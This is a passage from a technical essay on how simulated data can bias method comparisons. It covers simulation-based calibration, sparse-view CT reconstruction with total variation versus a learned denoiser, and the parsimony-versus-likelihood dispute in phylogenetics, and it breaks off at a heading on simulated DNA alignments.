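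1. Draw a true parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the model with that value.
3. Run the algorithm on the data to obtain L draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws lie below the true value. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat the process many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the algorithm is correct and its draws are independent, the histogram should be flat apart from random variation. For any given data set, the true value is a random draw from the posterior, just like the algorithm's L draws, so it is equally likely to take any of the L + 1 places when all the values are put in order. With three draws, for example, each of the ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3 should occur a quarter of the time. Talts and colleagues mostly used 100 draws and 10,000 simulated data sets.

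A single simulation can make a faulty program look better than a correct one. Suppose a parameter has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement adds normal noise with variance 1. If the true value is 0 and the measurement is 2.1, the correct posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so the true value lies 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. A program that mistakenly sets both variances to 10 gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.24, which puts the true value only 0.5 standard deviations away. Over many simulations, the program's posteriors are too wide, so the true values fall near the middle of the posterior draws too often.

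The histogram then has a hump in the middle. Posteriors that are too narrow produce a U shape, and a slope indicates that the draws are systematically too high or too low. In one experiment, Talts and colleagues simulated a regression coefficient with a prior standard deviation of 10 but fitted the model with one of 1, and the histogram showed the expected U shape. The check also revealed a strong bias in automatic differentiation variational inference, a fast approximate algorithm, on a simple linear regression.

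An incorrect computation can still produce a flat histogram. An algorithm that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior passes the standard check, because the true values come from the prior too. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show how the errors cancel. When they separated the data sets with high averages from those with low averages, the ranks were far from uniform in each group, but the combined histogram was flat.

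Their remedy is to rank a quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameters, such as the likelihood (the probability of the data given the parameters). After a handful of simulations, this exposed the algorithm that ignored all the data. When the algorithm ignored one of three data points, reliable detection took about 20 simulations. When it ignored one of 20, the discrepancy in the likelihood of the whole data set was still small after 1,000 simulations, because the resulting posterior was nearly correct.

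Errors in different regions of the prior can also cancel out, or a small faulty region can go unnoticed among many good results. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses the check on parameter values that are plausible given the actual observations. It draws true values from the posterior instead of the prior, simulates additional data, and fits the model to the real and simulated data together. In a model with 50 groups of five observations, this revealed a fault that the original check had missed.

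None of these refinements tests whether the model describes reality. Talts and colleagues limit their claims to the computation, and Modrák and colleagues recommend additional checks against real data. One is the posterior predictive check, which fits the model to the real observations, simulates new data from the fitted model and tests whether the real data look typical of them. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as one of the few diagnostics that can detect a wrong simulator. But faulty inference can also cause a failed check, and a successful check doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a wrong answer can fit the data perfectly, as in the two-pixel example.

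Researchers can also deliberately make the model that generates the data differ from the one they fit. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) does this and compares models by how far their rank histograms depart from uniformity. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) simulated data with an interaction between two predictors that the fitted regression left out. None of the three inference methods it compared remained valid, including the calibration algorithm the paper proposes.

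## Sparse-view CT: the same comparison with and without the inverse crime

An inverse crime can make a comparison of methods misleading if it improves some methods' results more than others'. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (Abo Oraig, 2026) tests for this in CT scans taken from only a few angles. It compares two reconstruction methods on the same images, using data simulated first with the methods' own matrix and then on a finer grid. At low noise, which method did better could depend on how the data were simulated.

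### Two ways to make up for missing angles

The main experiments use 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. A simulated detector with 40 bins records each digit from 20 angles, which gives 800 readings for 784 unknown pixels. The readings still don't fully determine the image, because 79 independent pixel patterns have no effect on them and many others have very little. The method has to fill in these patterns from assumptions about what images look like.

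Total variation (TV) regularisation assumes that images consist of flat areas with sharp edges. It minimises

½‖Ax − y‖² + λ TV(x)

where TV(x) adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A flat area adds nothing to the penalty, whereas noise adds a little at almost every pixel. Unlike a penalty on squared differences, TV charges a sudden step no more than a gradual slope of the same height, so it doesn't blur edges as much. Abo Oraig used two versions. One places no limits on the pixel values during the calculation, while the other, "box-constrained" TV, keeps them between 0 and 1.

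The learned method replaces the penalty with a neural network that removes noise from pictures. Abo Oraig trained the network on 59,500 clean digits with artificial noise added. The training involved no scanner data and no A. To reconstruct an image, the method repeats the step

x_next = D(x − ηAᵀ(Ax − y))

Here Ax − y is the misfit to the readings, Aᵀ spreads it back along the beams, η is a step size, and D is the denoising network. Each step improves the fit a little, then makes the picture look more like a digit. Specialists call this method "plug-and-play" because the same denoiser can be used with any A.

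Abo Oraig tuned both methods on 100 validation images, separately for each noise level and each way of making the data, then tested them on 200 other digit images. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error. A gain of 3 decibels (dB) means half the mean squared error, and 1 dB means about a fifth less.

### Four versions of the data

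In the inverse-crime version, the readings are Ax plus Gaussian noise, with the same A that both methods use. For the other three, Abo Oraig enlarged each digit to 140 × 140 pixels, projected it at the same 20 angles, and summed the readings in groups of five to return to 40 bins per angle. These three versions differ only in how they fill in the new pixels. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies each old pixel into a 5 × 5 block, so the object stays the same. Bicubic and bilinear interpolation both smooth the object, bilinear more strongly.

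Nearest-neighbour enlargement produces a strict refinement of the coarse grid, which Lionheart advises against. The readings here still differ slightly from those on the coarse grid, presumably because the projection program rotates the image and interpolates instead of computing exact beam lengths.

The table shows the learned method's lead over TV in decibels, so a negative number means TV did better. The model error is the average length of the vector S(x) − Ax.

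| Data and opponent | Model error | No noise | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse crime, unconstrained TV | 0 | −6.43 | +0.07 | +3.86 | +1.03 |
| Nearest-neighbour, unconstrained TV | 0.03 | −5.86 | +0.16 | +3.86 | +1.02 |
| Bicubic, unconstrained TV | 0.09 | −3.29 | +1.02 | +4.02 | +1.08 |
| Bilinear, unconstrained TV | 0.10 | −0.97 | +1.76 | +3.94 | +0.85 |
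| Inverse crime, box-constrained TV | 0 | −12.93 | −0.75 | +3.33 | +0.65 |
| Bicubic, box-constrained TV | 0.09 | −5.13 | +0.35 | +3.48 | +0.69 |

At noise 0.01, the learned method and unconstrained TV look equally good on the inverse-crime data, but the learned method is 1.76 dB better on the bilinear data. Box-constrained TV beats the learned method by 0.75 dB on the inverse-crime data and loses to it by 0.35 dB on the bilinear data. The 95 per cent intervals for the 0.75 dB and 0.35 dB differences allow for variation between test images, and both exclude zero.

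At noise 0.05 and above, the choice of data hardly matters. With 20 angles, the lead over unconstrained TV differs by at most 0.16 dB between the inverse-crime data and the bicubic data.

### Why the effect depends on the noise

With 800 readings, the noise vector has a typical length of √800 times the noise level, which is 1.41 at noise 0.05 and 0.28 at noise 0.01. The bicubic model error of 0.09 is about 6 per cent of that length at noise 0.05 and almost a third at 0.01. If the two errors are roughly perpendicular, adding the model error lengthens the total by only 0.2 per cent at noise 0.05, but by 5 per cent at 0.01. If the reconstruction error grew in proportion, a 5 per cent increase would mean a loss of about 0.4 dB, whereas unconstrained TV lost about 0.6 dB.

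The learned method's score rose slightly, from 29.1 to 29.4 dB, which contributed to the change in the lead. In the inverse-crime version, removing the last of the noise raises unconstrained TV from 29.0 to 36.0 dB but the learned method only from 29.1 to 29.6 dB. Errors in the data are evidently not the learned method's main limitation at this point, so a small model error can't do it much harm.

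The number of steps probably explains part of this. At low noise, tuning selected only five steps. For a pattern whose singular value is a tenth of the largest, five steps without the denoiser would cover only 5 per cent of the distance to the solution that fits the data. The denoiser therefore mostly determines the weak patterns, and the method doesn't magnify their errors. TV with a small λ fits the data much more closely. In the noise-free inverse crime, the best λ for box-constrained TV was almost zero, and its score of 42.5 dB fell to about 35 dB on the bicubic data. Abo Oraig similarly suggests that TV does worse when the data contain model error because it fits them almost exactly, but did not test this.

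The direction of the model error matters as well as its size, as in the two-pixel example. The bicubic and bilinear errors are almost the same size, 0.09 and 0.10, but without noise the learned method trails by 3.29 dB with the bicubic error and by 0.97 dB with the bilinear one.

The scoring is also a problem, because bicubic and bilinear interpolation change the object but the study still compares every reconstruction with the original digit. A method that perfectly recovered the smoothed object would be penalized for the smoothing, and this may hurt TV more because TV fits the data more closely. With nearest-neighbour enlargement, which leaves the object unchanged, the lead at noise 0.01 moves by only 0.09 dB, so much of the larger change may come from smoothing the object rather than refining the grid. Abo Oraig did not run box-constrained TV on the nearest-neighbour data, so it is unclear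 whether the winner would have changed there too.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment uses tiny images, one draw of noise per condition and one small denoiser of eight layers. Training the denoiser three times with different random seeds changed its lead on digits at noise 0.05 by only about 0.03 dB, but a different architecture might behave differently. Abo Oraig tried 88 combinations of settings for the learned method but only 17 values of λ for TV. He also retuned the methods for each version of the data, so some of the differences between versions may come from the tuning. He made the bicubic version the standard for later experiments only after seeing all four sets of results.

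The finer grid reduces the inverse crime but does not remove it, because the same projection program produces both sets of readings, at exactly the angles the methods assume. Abo Oraig describes the remaining difference as a resampling effect, unlike the unknown errors of a real scanner.

A separate experiment introduced one such error by giving the methods slightly wrong angles. At noise 0.05, random angle errors with a standard deviation of 4 degrees cut the learned method's lead over unconstrained TV from 3.86 to 2.98 dB, a much larger change than any of the finer grids caused at that noise level. Shifting every angle by 4 degrees cut the lead further, to 1.49 dB, but mostly because the reconstruction came out rotated. When its reconstruction was compared with a digit rotated by the same amount, the learned method scored as well as before. These tests kept the original settings, and retuning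 might have recovered some of the loss.

At noise 0.05, training and testing the denoiser on the same kind of image, handwritten digits, affected the comparison more than the inverse crime did. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the same denoiser was 3.05 dB behind unconstrained TV, whereas it had led by 3.70 dB on digits in the same experiment. On the finer grids, it was between 2.8 and 3.9 dB behind. A denoiser trained on clothing beat TV on clothing by 2.2 dB, so the main cause was the mismatch between the training and test images.

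That isn't a fault if the method will only reconstruct digits. But the 3.5 dB lead did not carry over to medical images, even when the training data matched. Abo Oraig trained a new denoiser on 8,960 CT slices and tested it on slices from 40 other patients, at three doses and three numbers of angles, with data simulated on a grid twice as fine. Its PSNR ranged from 0.93 dB below that of a well-tuned, box-constrained TV to 0.33 dB above it. The images, their size, the noise and the geometry all changed at once, so the experiment can't show why the lead didn't carry over.

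### A different solver and a different medium

In the seismic test in *AdjointFlow*, switching from a fourth-order to a second-order solver made almost no difference, which looks like a contrary result. The method first sends the recorded waves backwards through a simple model of the ground to produce a rough picture, which a network then refines. The benchmark has 16 sources 1,270 metres down and 129 receivers near the surface, and the task is to map the speed of sound between them.

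The order of a solver describes how fast its error shrinks as the grid gets finer. Halving the spacing divides the error by about 4 for a second-order solver and 16 for a fourth-order one, so both are accurate on a fine enough grid. A rough calculation suggests that the grid here was fine enough. If the map's 128 rows reach down to the sources, they are about 10 metres apart. At the source's central frequency of 5 Hz and a typical speed of 3 kilometres per second, the wavelength is 600 metres, or 60 grid points. The usual second-order approximation in space then gets the wave's speed wrong by about 0.05 per cent. Over the longest diagonal of the map, this would put the wave's phase off by half a degree, or about four degrees for a wave of twice the frequency.

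The method also discards most of the recorded detail before the network uses it. It keeps only the strong components of the recordings' Fourier transform, about one number in 200. Its reconstructions have an average relative error of 9.7 per cent even when the solver is the same, so a tiny numerical difference would be hard to notice.

The test has some value, because a network trained on one solver's output might have learned that solver's numerical quirks and failed without them. There is no sign that this happened, but the two solvers probably agreed so closely on this grid that any such quirks would have been tiny.

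*Sediment Concentration Estimation via Multiscale Inverse Problem and Stochastic Homogenization* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger change. It estimates how much sand is in a river from sound passing through the water. The method treats the mixture as a smooth medium whose properties depend on the local probability of finding sand, rather than tracking individual grains. In a test headed "Inverse crime", the researchers generated data from this smooth medium and recovered the medium well, although one of the two ways of measuring the misfit left some ripples near the boundary.

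Li and colleagues then simulated a medium in which each cell of a 5,000 × 5,000 grid contained either sand or water, and inverted the data on a 500 × 500 grid. The reconstructed medium now had ripples, and the estimates of total sand differed from the true values by about 4 to 14 per cent, depending on the technique and on which of three definitions of the true value they used. Averaging the data from 50 random arrangements of the grains reduced the ripples but made the estimate worse for one of the two sand profiles. They explain that averaging reduces random variation but not the systematic difference between grains and a smooth medium. All eight estimates are too low, which fits this explanation.

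They give no sand totals for the inverse-crime test, so one can't calculate how much of the error came from the change of medium. Still, their comparison tests the simplification on which the whole method depends, the smooth medium, which a change of solver order would leave untested.

### Networks that never use the operator

TV and the plug-and-play method both use A explicitly, so comparing them doesn't settle the dispute over methods that learn only from pairs of images and simulated readings.

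The defence in *Data driven regularization by projection*, that its method uses only the training pairs, is weak because the method can still reproduce the errors of inverting A. The method writes new readings as a weighted sum of the training readings, then adds up the training images with the same weights. Suppose the two-pixel scanner from earlier supplies two training pairs: the image (1, 0) with readings (1, 0.99), and the image (0, 1) with readings (0.99, 1). New readings of (1.99, 1.99) are the sum of the two training readings, so the method correctly returns (1, 1). The miscalibrated readings (2.00, 1.98) are twice the first pair's readings, so it returns (2, 0), the same wrong answer as inverting A.

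This happens because the training readings are the columns of A. More generally, if a simulator is linear, the training pairs determine its output for every weighted sum of the training images. The model error is then zero for all such images, even though the method never calls the simulator.

The paper's own experiments used photographs of faces, reduced to 100 × 100 pixels, and 70 projection angles. With 1,000 training pairs, the learned operator already reproduced the simulator's readings for a new face very closely, and the error appeared to fall exponentially as the number of pairs grew. Reconstructions from noise-free test data stayed stable up to about 7,000 pairs, but with 1 per cent noise they oscillated badly at 5,000. The method behaves much like an explicit inversion on its own data, and Abo Oraig's results suggest that methods which fit the data closely can degrade the most when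 the generator changes.

That evidence is indirect, because Abo Oraig's denoiser learned only from images and the method received A separately. A direct test would keep the training pairs and change only the test readings, computing them on a finer grid or with slightly different angles. *AdjointFlow* ran this kind of test by changing the solver, but the change was probably too small for the result to be conclusive.

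Zhao, Gallo and colleagues (2015) are more candid in *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks*. They trained networks to repair photographs and compared several loss functions, the measures of error that training is meant to reduce. In one task, the networks had to sharpen low-resolution pictures made by blurring and shrinking the originals. The researchers made the training and test data the same way, and they concede that "it could be argued that we did commit the inverse crime".

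In their defence, they argue that a simulation should resemble the real process, and that a camera's lens and sensor blur light in a similar way. This supports their choice of simulator, but not the use of exactly the same blur in training and testing. They also say they only wanted to rank the loss functions. A different blur might make all the networks worse, but they expected the networks' relative performance to stay the same.

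They checked this by widening the blur from 3 to 5 pixels. The scores below are from MS-SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. "Mix" is the paper's proposed loss function.

| Loss function used in training | Original blur | Wider blur |
|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0.9829 | 0.9752 |
| Absolute error | 0.9826 | 0.9744 |
| Squared error | 0.9816 | 0.9748 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the relationship held, and Mix stays first. But absolute error and squared error swap places, although the paper elsewhere stresses the advantage of absolute error. The differences are very small and reported without error bars, so the swap may be due to chance. Mix's lead of only 0.0003 on the original blur may be too.

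The CT study shows that an inverse crime can change the ranking of methods, since box-constrained TV and the learned method swapped places at noise 0.01. But those two methods use the data in very different ways, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture and training images. Such similar networks probably benefit about equally from a shared simulator, which makes Zhao and colleagues' defence more plausible than it would have been for the CT comparison. Still, when the gaps between methods are this small, even a slight difference in benefit can change the order.

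## Evolutionary trees: parsimony against likelihood on simulated anatomy

Palaeontologists also use simulated data to work out which method best reconstructs evolutionary trees from anatomy, and since 2014 they have argued over how to simulate it. Nobody knows a true tree for certain, except for a few laboratory viruses whose ancestry researchers recorded, so most comparisons use invented species that evolve on a computer. Of the two rival methods, only likelihood uses an explicit model of evolution, and the way the data were simulated has sometimes determined whether it or parsimony performed better.

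### Two ways to infer a tree

An evolutionary tree has the species under study at its tips and their common ancestors at the points where branches meet. For most extinct species, anatomy is the only evidence. Researchers code it as characters, for example by scoring a species 1 if it has a certain bone and 0 if it doesn't. The inverse problem is to recover the tree from the resulting matrix of species and characters.

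Parsimony chooses the tree that requires the fewest changes. Suppose species A and B have the bone and C and D lack it. A tree that pairs A with B and C with D needs only one change, on the branch between the pairs, while the other two pairings need two. Characters often conflict because the same state can arise more than once or disappear again, which biologists call homoplasy, so parsimony minimizes the total number of changes over all characters.

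A variant called implied weighting gives less influence to characters with a lot of homoplasy. It scores each character as h/(h + k), where h is the number of changes beyond the minimum and the researcher chooses k. With k = 2, the first extra change adds 0.33 to the score and the tenth adds only 0.015. With a very large k, every extra change adds about the same amount, as in ordinary equal-weights parsimony.

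Likelihood methods use a substitution model, a probability model of character change along the branches. Their central calculation gives the probability of the data given a particular tree and model, as Rivas and Eddy explain for DNA and proteins in *Probabilistic Phylogenetic Inference with Insertions and Deletions* (2008). Maximum likelihood picks the tree that makes this probability highest. A Bayesian analysis combines this probability with a prior and returns a sample of trees from the posterior.

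The usual substitution model for anatomy is the Mk model, where k is the number of states (not the k of implied weighting). With two states, a character switches in either direction at the same rate α, and the chance that the two ends of a branch of duration t differ is

½(1 − e^(−2αt))

The branch length is αt, the expected number of changes per character. At a length of 0.1, a character differs between the two ends of the branch with probability 0.09. At a length of 1, the probability is only 0.43, because a second change often undoes the first. The Mk model allows for such hidden changes, whereas parsimony counts only the minimum number of changes needed to explain the data.

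### Why shared branch lengths matter

In its usual form, the Mk model gives all characters the same relative branch lengths. Some characters may evolve faster than others, but a character's rate multiplies every branch length by the same factor. Under this model, if a lineage's teeth evolved unusually fast, its feet must have done so too.

Parsimony can pick the wrong tree when some branches are much longer than others. Suppose the true tree pairs A with B and C with D. The branches leading to A and C are long, with a 0.4 chance of a change on each, and the other three branches each have a 0.1 chance. A and C will then often arrive at the same state independently. In 12.4 per cent of characters, A and C share one state while B and D share the other, but only 6.8 per cent of characters support the true pairing. Parsimony therefore tends to pair A with C, and adding characters makes this error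 more likely. Biologists call this long-branch attraction. A likelihood method with the Mk model can avoid it, because it also estimates the branch lengths and so allows for A and C matching by chance.

Now suppose a separate coin toss for each species and each character decides whether the chance of change on the branch to that species is 0.4 or 0.1. The average amount of change is the same as before, but 9.5 per cent of characters now support the true pairing and 7.0 per cent support each wrong one, so parsimony finds the right tree given enough characters. Parsimony can therefore fail when branch lengths are unequal and shared across characters, and the Mk model has exactly the parameters needed to avoid this error.

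### Data from the fitted model

Wright and Hillis (2014), in *Bayesian Analysis Using a Simple Likelihood Model Outperforms Parsimony*, simulated two-state characters with a process that was effectively the Mk model. They used a 75-species tree from an earlier study of amphibians and generated matrices of 350 and 1,000 characters. In some matrices, all characters evolved at one rate. In others, they drew each character's rate from a gamma distribution, but the relative branch lengths were the same for all characters.

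They measured error with the Robinson–Foulds distance. Each internal branch of a tree splits the species into two groups, and the distance counts the splits that appear in one tree but not the other. A fully resolved tree of 75 species has 72 such splits, so the largest possible distance is 144.

At the lowest rates of evolution, both methods got nearly one branch in five wrong because few characters had changed. Both did best at about one expected change per character. At higher rates, parsimony got worse faster than the Bayesian method, and the gap was especially large when three quarters of the data were missing. When Wright and Hillis selectively removed the slowest-evolving characters, accuracy fell much more with parsimony than with the Bayesian method.

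The way they summarised and scored the trees also suits the Bayesian method. They combined its sample of trees into a majority-rule consensus, which keeps each split that appears in more than half of the sample. Suppose that a split has posterior probability p. Including it lowers the Robinson–Foulds distance by 1 if the split is real and raises it by 1 if not, so the expected change is

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

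This is negative when p is above ½, so if the posterior is correct, no method can achieve a smaller expected distance with the same data than the majority-rule tree. If the generator exactly matched the Bayesian model and its prior, no method could beat that tree on average, and the experiment could only measure how much worse the others did. Wright and Hillis used one fixed tree instead of drawing trees from the prior, so that guarantee doesn't strictly apply, but their result is what one would expect when the generator matches the model so closely.

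### Changing the state frequencies

O'Reilly, Puttick and colleagues (2016) suspected that this match had favoured the Mk model, and tried to avoid the match in *Bayesian methods outperform parsimony but at the expense of precision*. They kept the 75-species tree but simulated DNA with HKY, a more complicated substitution model, then recorded only whether each letter was a purine (A or G, coded 0) or a pyrimidine (C or T, coded 1).

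This changed less than it might seem. In the HKY model, both purines turn into pyrimidines at the same total rate, so the recoding removes most of the extra complexity. If π₁ is the long-run frequency of state 1 and μ sets the overall rate, the chance of going from 0 to 1 along a branch is

π₁(1 − e^(−μt))

With π₁ = ½ and μ = 2α, this reduces to the Mk formula. The simulation used unequal frequencies, which violates the Mk model, and its rates varied continuously, whereas the fitted model allowed only a few rate classes. But the characters still shared the same relative branch lengths.

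For each matrix size, O'Reilly and colleagues generated 1,000 matrices. They repeated the comparison on those with a realistic amount of homoplasy, which they measured with the consistency index. The index is the smallest possible number of changes divided by the number the tree requires, so it equals 1 if there is no homoplasy. They set the minimum at 0.26, and about one matrix in seven or eight passed. The table gives median Robinson–Foulds distances.

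| Method | 100 characters, all | 100 characters, realistic | 350 characters, all | 350 characters, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, Mk model | 45 | 40.5 | 20 | 19.5 |
| Parsimony, equal weights | 61 | 53 | 27 | 28 |
| Implied weighting, k = 10 | 63 | 55.5 | 28 | 30 |
| Implied weighting, k = 2 | 89 | 77 | 36 | 36 |

The Bayesian method ranked first throughout, but this was partly because its trees contained fewer groups. Replacing a right split with a wrong one adds 2 to the distance, while leaving the relationship unresolved adds only 1. A tree with no groups would have a distance of 72, which is better than the median of 89 for implied weighting with k = 2.

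Smith reanalysed the same matrices in *Bayesian and parsimony approaches reconstruct informative trees from simulated morphological datasets*. Smith removed the least-supported groups step by step and compared the methods at equal resolution, mainly by counting how many sets of four species had the right relationships. Implied weighting then matched the accuracy of the Bayesian method, except at very small k, while equal-weights parsimony remained worse. Much of the Bayesian lead over implied weighting had therefore come from the settings and how the trees were reported. The Bayesian method may still have had an advantage from shared branch lengths, since Smith used the same data.

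### Placing changes at random

Goloboff, Torres and Arias (2018) dropped the assumption that characters share branch lengths and placed each change on a branch chosen uniformly at random. The number of extra changes per character followed a roughly exponential distribution fitted to 158 real matrices. They compared Mk-based likelihood and Bayesian methods with equal-weights parsimony and with implied weighting at values of k from 2 to 200, and found implied weighting the most accurate.

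In such data, a branch with many changes in one set of characters is no more likely than any other to have many changes in a second set, so estimating its length from all the characters together no longer helps to interpret each one. However, Goloboff, Pittman and colleagues (2019), in *Morphological Data Sets Fit a Common Mechanism Much More Poorly than DNA*, note that the resulting patterns have the same probabilities as they would if all branches had the same length for every character. Similarly, in the coin-toss example, each branch to a species behaves on average as if its chance of change were 0.25. An Mk model with equal branch lengths could therefore describe the data fairly well, except for how homoplasy varies between characters. The generator mainly removes the long branches that mislead parsimony.

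A dispute over DNA had already shown that branch lengths can also vary in ways that mislead likelihood. In 2004, Kolaczkowski and Thornton simulated sequences in which some sites had long branches to one pair of species and other sites had long branches to another pair. No single set of branch lengths describes such a mixture, and parsimony recovered the right tree under some conditions where likelihood assuming a single set failed. Philippe and colleagues replied in 2005 that the long and short branches had averaged out, so that no species had evolved faster than the others overall. When two unrelated lineages did evolve faster, likelihood outperformed parsimony over a wide range of conditions, unless the variation between sites was unrealistically strong.

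### An inverse crime in the other direction?

Parsimony contains no explicit forward model, so it cannot commit an inverse crime in the strict sense of S = A. But Tuffley and Steel proved in 1997 that parsimony and maximum likelihood choose the same tree if the likelihood model gives every character its own length on every branch. For 75 species and 350 characters, this model needs 51,450 branch lengths, compared with 147 for the basic Mk model. O'Reilly, Puttick and colleagues replied to Goloboff, Torres and Arias in *Empirical realism of simulated data is more important than the model* (2018). They compared the random-placement generator to this model and called it "an almost polar opposite" of their own.

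They also ran the published code to produce 2,000 matrices and found too many characters that fitted the tree perfectly and too few with a very low consistency index. Implied weighting relies on consistent characters to outweigh the others, so the excess of perfectly fitting characters gave it a second advantage. By Wirgin's wider definition, the test comes close to an inverse crime in favour of weighted parsimony, although the Mk model may describe the same data reasonably well.

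O'Reilly and colleagues concede that proportional branch lengths are unrealistic, but argue that a simulation should be judged by whether its matrices resemble real ones, not by the process that produced them. This argument is only partly convincing, because two generators can produce the same amount of homoplasy on different branches, and the four-species example shows that the placement can determine whether parsimony succeeds.

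They also argue that their data clearly violated the Mk model because the Bayesian method often failed to recover the tree, but that failure doesn't establish a violation. Wright and Hillis's Bayesian analyses also made many errors at low evolutionary rates, although the fitted model closely matched the generator. A hundred characters may contain too little information to resolve 72 splits.

### Simulations that fit neither method

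Keating, Sansom and colleagues (2020), in *Morphological Phylogenetics Evaluated Using Novel Evolutionary Simulations*, list nine earlier comparisons, only two of which generated characters without branch lengths. One was by Goloboff, Torres and Arias. The other, by members of O'Reilly's group in 2019, recommended the Bayesian method. It assigned states directly to the species at the tips of 32-species trees, then selected matrices to match the consistency of real characters.

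When the consistency index was above about 0.5, the methods usually differed by only one Robinson–Foulds unit. In the most conflicting data, the Bayesian method's median distance was 25 units lower than that of implied weighting, but it avoided false groups by returning almost no groups. With 100 two-state characters, a typical Bayesian tree from these data had only one resolved node, compared with 30 for implied weighting. Implied weighting did slightly better in some matrices with more than two states and moderate consistency.

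Keating and colleagues did not start from a fixed tree. They let the tree and the characters evolve together until they had 32 species with 128, 512 or 1,024 characters. In their first simulator, lineages split and die out at random, and every character has a 2 per cent chance of flipping at each time step. After t steps, the chance that a character differs from its starting state is

½(1 − 0.96^t)

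This is the Mk formula with time counted in steps, and all characters share the same branch durations. The way the tree forms is new, but the characters still closely match the Bayesian method's model.

The second simulator better tests how the methods handle data that fit neither one's assumptions. It contains 128 digital organisms, each a string of zeros and ones, and measures their fitness against a slowly changing environment. Fitter organisms are more likely to reproduce, and their mutated copies replace the least fit. A lineage becomes a new species once it has changed enough. Unrelated lineages can adapt in the same way and end up with similar strings, which violates the Mk model's assumption that characters change independently and at random.

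Bayesian consensus trees were closer to the truth on data from both simulators. But on the data simulated with natural selection, the methods found about the same number of correct groups, and the Bayesian trees scored better because they contained fewer false ones. When Keating and colleagues instead compared the single best-supported Bayesian tree with the most parsimonious trees, they found little difference.

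With natural selection, fewer than half of the groups were correct on average, whichever method was used. Adding characters didn't help, because they had evolved under the same selection and repeated the same false signals. Accuracy was this low even though the data contained less homoplasy than those from the first simulator. O'Reilly and colleagues' filter would not have detected the problem, because it measures only total homoplasy, not which species share it.

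### What real characters can show

The simulations support some findings that do not depend on a single model for generating the data. Large matrices of consistent characters give similar trees under all the main methods, and with small or conflicting matrices, the choice of whether to report weakly supported groups matters a great deal. But a simulation cannot establish whether real characters share branch lengths.

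Goloboff and colleagues tested whether all characters share branch lengths in 86 anatomical and 38 DNA data sets. They divided the characters of each data set into two parts and estimated the branch lengths separately from each. If all characters share branch lengths, the two sets of estimates should correlate. To allow for chance, they also simulated parts of the same size with shared lengths and checked whether the real correlation was unusually weak by comparison.

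They rejected shared lengths in 96 per cent of comparisons between anatomical regions and 58 per cent of those between stretches of DNA. When they divided the data at random, they rejected shared lengths in 44 per cent of cases for whole anatomical matrices and 10 per cent for DNA. Random division is less likely to reveal a difference, because characters with different branch lengths tend to end up in both halves. The results are strong evidence that the assumption of shared lengths describes anatomy poorly, and does so more often than for DNA.

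The same test counts against the random-placement generator, which predicts no correlation. Goloboff and colleagues rejected it at the 5 per cent level in 41 of 79 comparisons between anatomical regions. They then proposed an "episodic" generator, in which some characters can change only in certain parts of the tree. They rejected this generator less often, in 28 per cent of comparisons.

On matrices of 120 to 500 characters from the episodic generator, implied weighting with k = 12 did slightly better than the Bayesian method. The paper describes the Bayesian program as "rather robust" to this violation of the Mk model's assumptions. The Mk model can therefore be clearly wrong about how anatomy evolves and still produce trees almost as good as those from parsimony.

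Fossils provide a different check, because lineages that branched off early should tend to appear in older rocks. Sansom, Choate and colleagues (2018), in *Parsimony, not Bayesian analysis, recovers more stratigraphically congruent phylogenetic trees*, compared the methods on 167 matrices of four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants. Parsimony trees fitted the order of the fossils slightly better on all four measures. These data were not simulated, but researchers had originally built the matrices for parsimony and may have revised characters when the resulting trees looked implausible. Sansom and colleagues found mixed evidence for such a bias.

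They also compared the most parsimonious trees with individual trees from the Bayesian sample, not with its consensus. In Keating and colleagues' first simulator, individual Bayesian trees were further from the true tree than the most parsimonious trees were, but the Bayesian consensus was closer. The fossil result may therefore partly reflect the choice of trees.

Real matrices can also fall outside the range that the simulations covered. The large matrix of early limbed vertebrates in *Phylogeny of Paleozoic limbed vertebrates reassessed through revision and expansion* has a consistency index below 0.22. Its characters change about five times on average, though some change only once and others 30 or 40 times. O'Reilly and colleagues' filter would have excluded such a matrix as unrealistic, so the rankings from their filtered data are little evidence of which method would reconstruct this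 tree better.

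## Simulated DNA and protein alignments compared with real ones

Biologists who build trees from DNA or protein sequences can check their simulations against thousands of real data sets. They rarely know the true tree for one of these, but they can still test whether simulated sequences look like real ones and whether tree-building programs behave the same way on both.

### How to simulate an alignment

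An alignment is a table with one row for each species and one column, or site, for each position in the sequence. The letters in a column should all descend from the same position in a common ancestor. If one species has the sequence ACGTT and another has lost the G, the second row reads AC-TT, where the dash marks a gap.

A simulator starts with a random sequence at the root of a tree and follows the branches to the tips. On each branch, it redraws the letter at every site with probabilities from a substitution model. Where a branch splits, both descendants start with the same sequence. The simplest DNA model, Jukes–Cantor (JC), is the Mk model with four states, so all changes are equally likely. More elaborate models allow unequal letter frequencies, different rates for different changes, and sites that evolve at different speeds. Nearly all of these models treat the sites as independent.

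The inverse crime is convenient here because simulators and tree-building programs use the same models. A simulator needs a tree, substitution rates and letter frequencies, all of which a tree-building program estimates from a real alignment. *AliSim* (Ly-Trong, Naser-Khdour and colleagues, 2022) presents a popular simulator and lists its uses, including comparing methods, testing hypotheses and producing training data for machine learning.

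One reason to simulate alignments along the maximum likelihood tree is that this tree makes the real alignment as probable as possible under the model, so the new alignments should resemble the original in the features that the model can represent. Fitting can't add features that the model lacks. If fast-evolving sites cluster together in a real gene, for example, a model with independent sites will scatter them whatever its parameter values.

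### Telling real alignments from simulated ones

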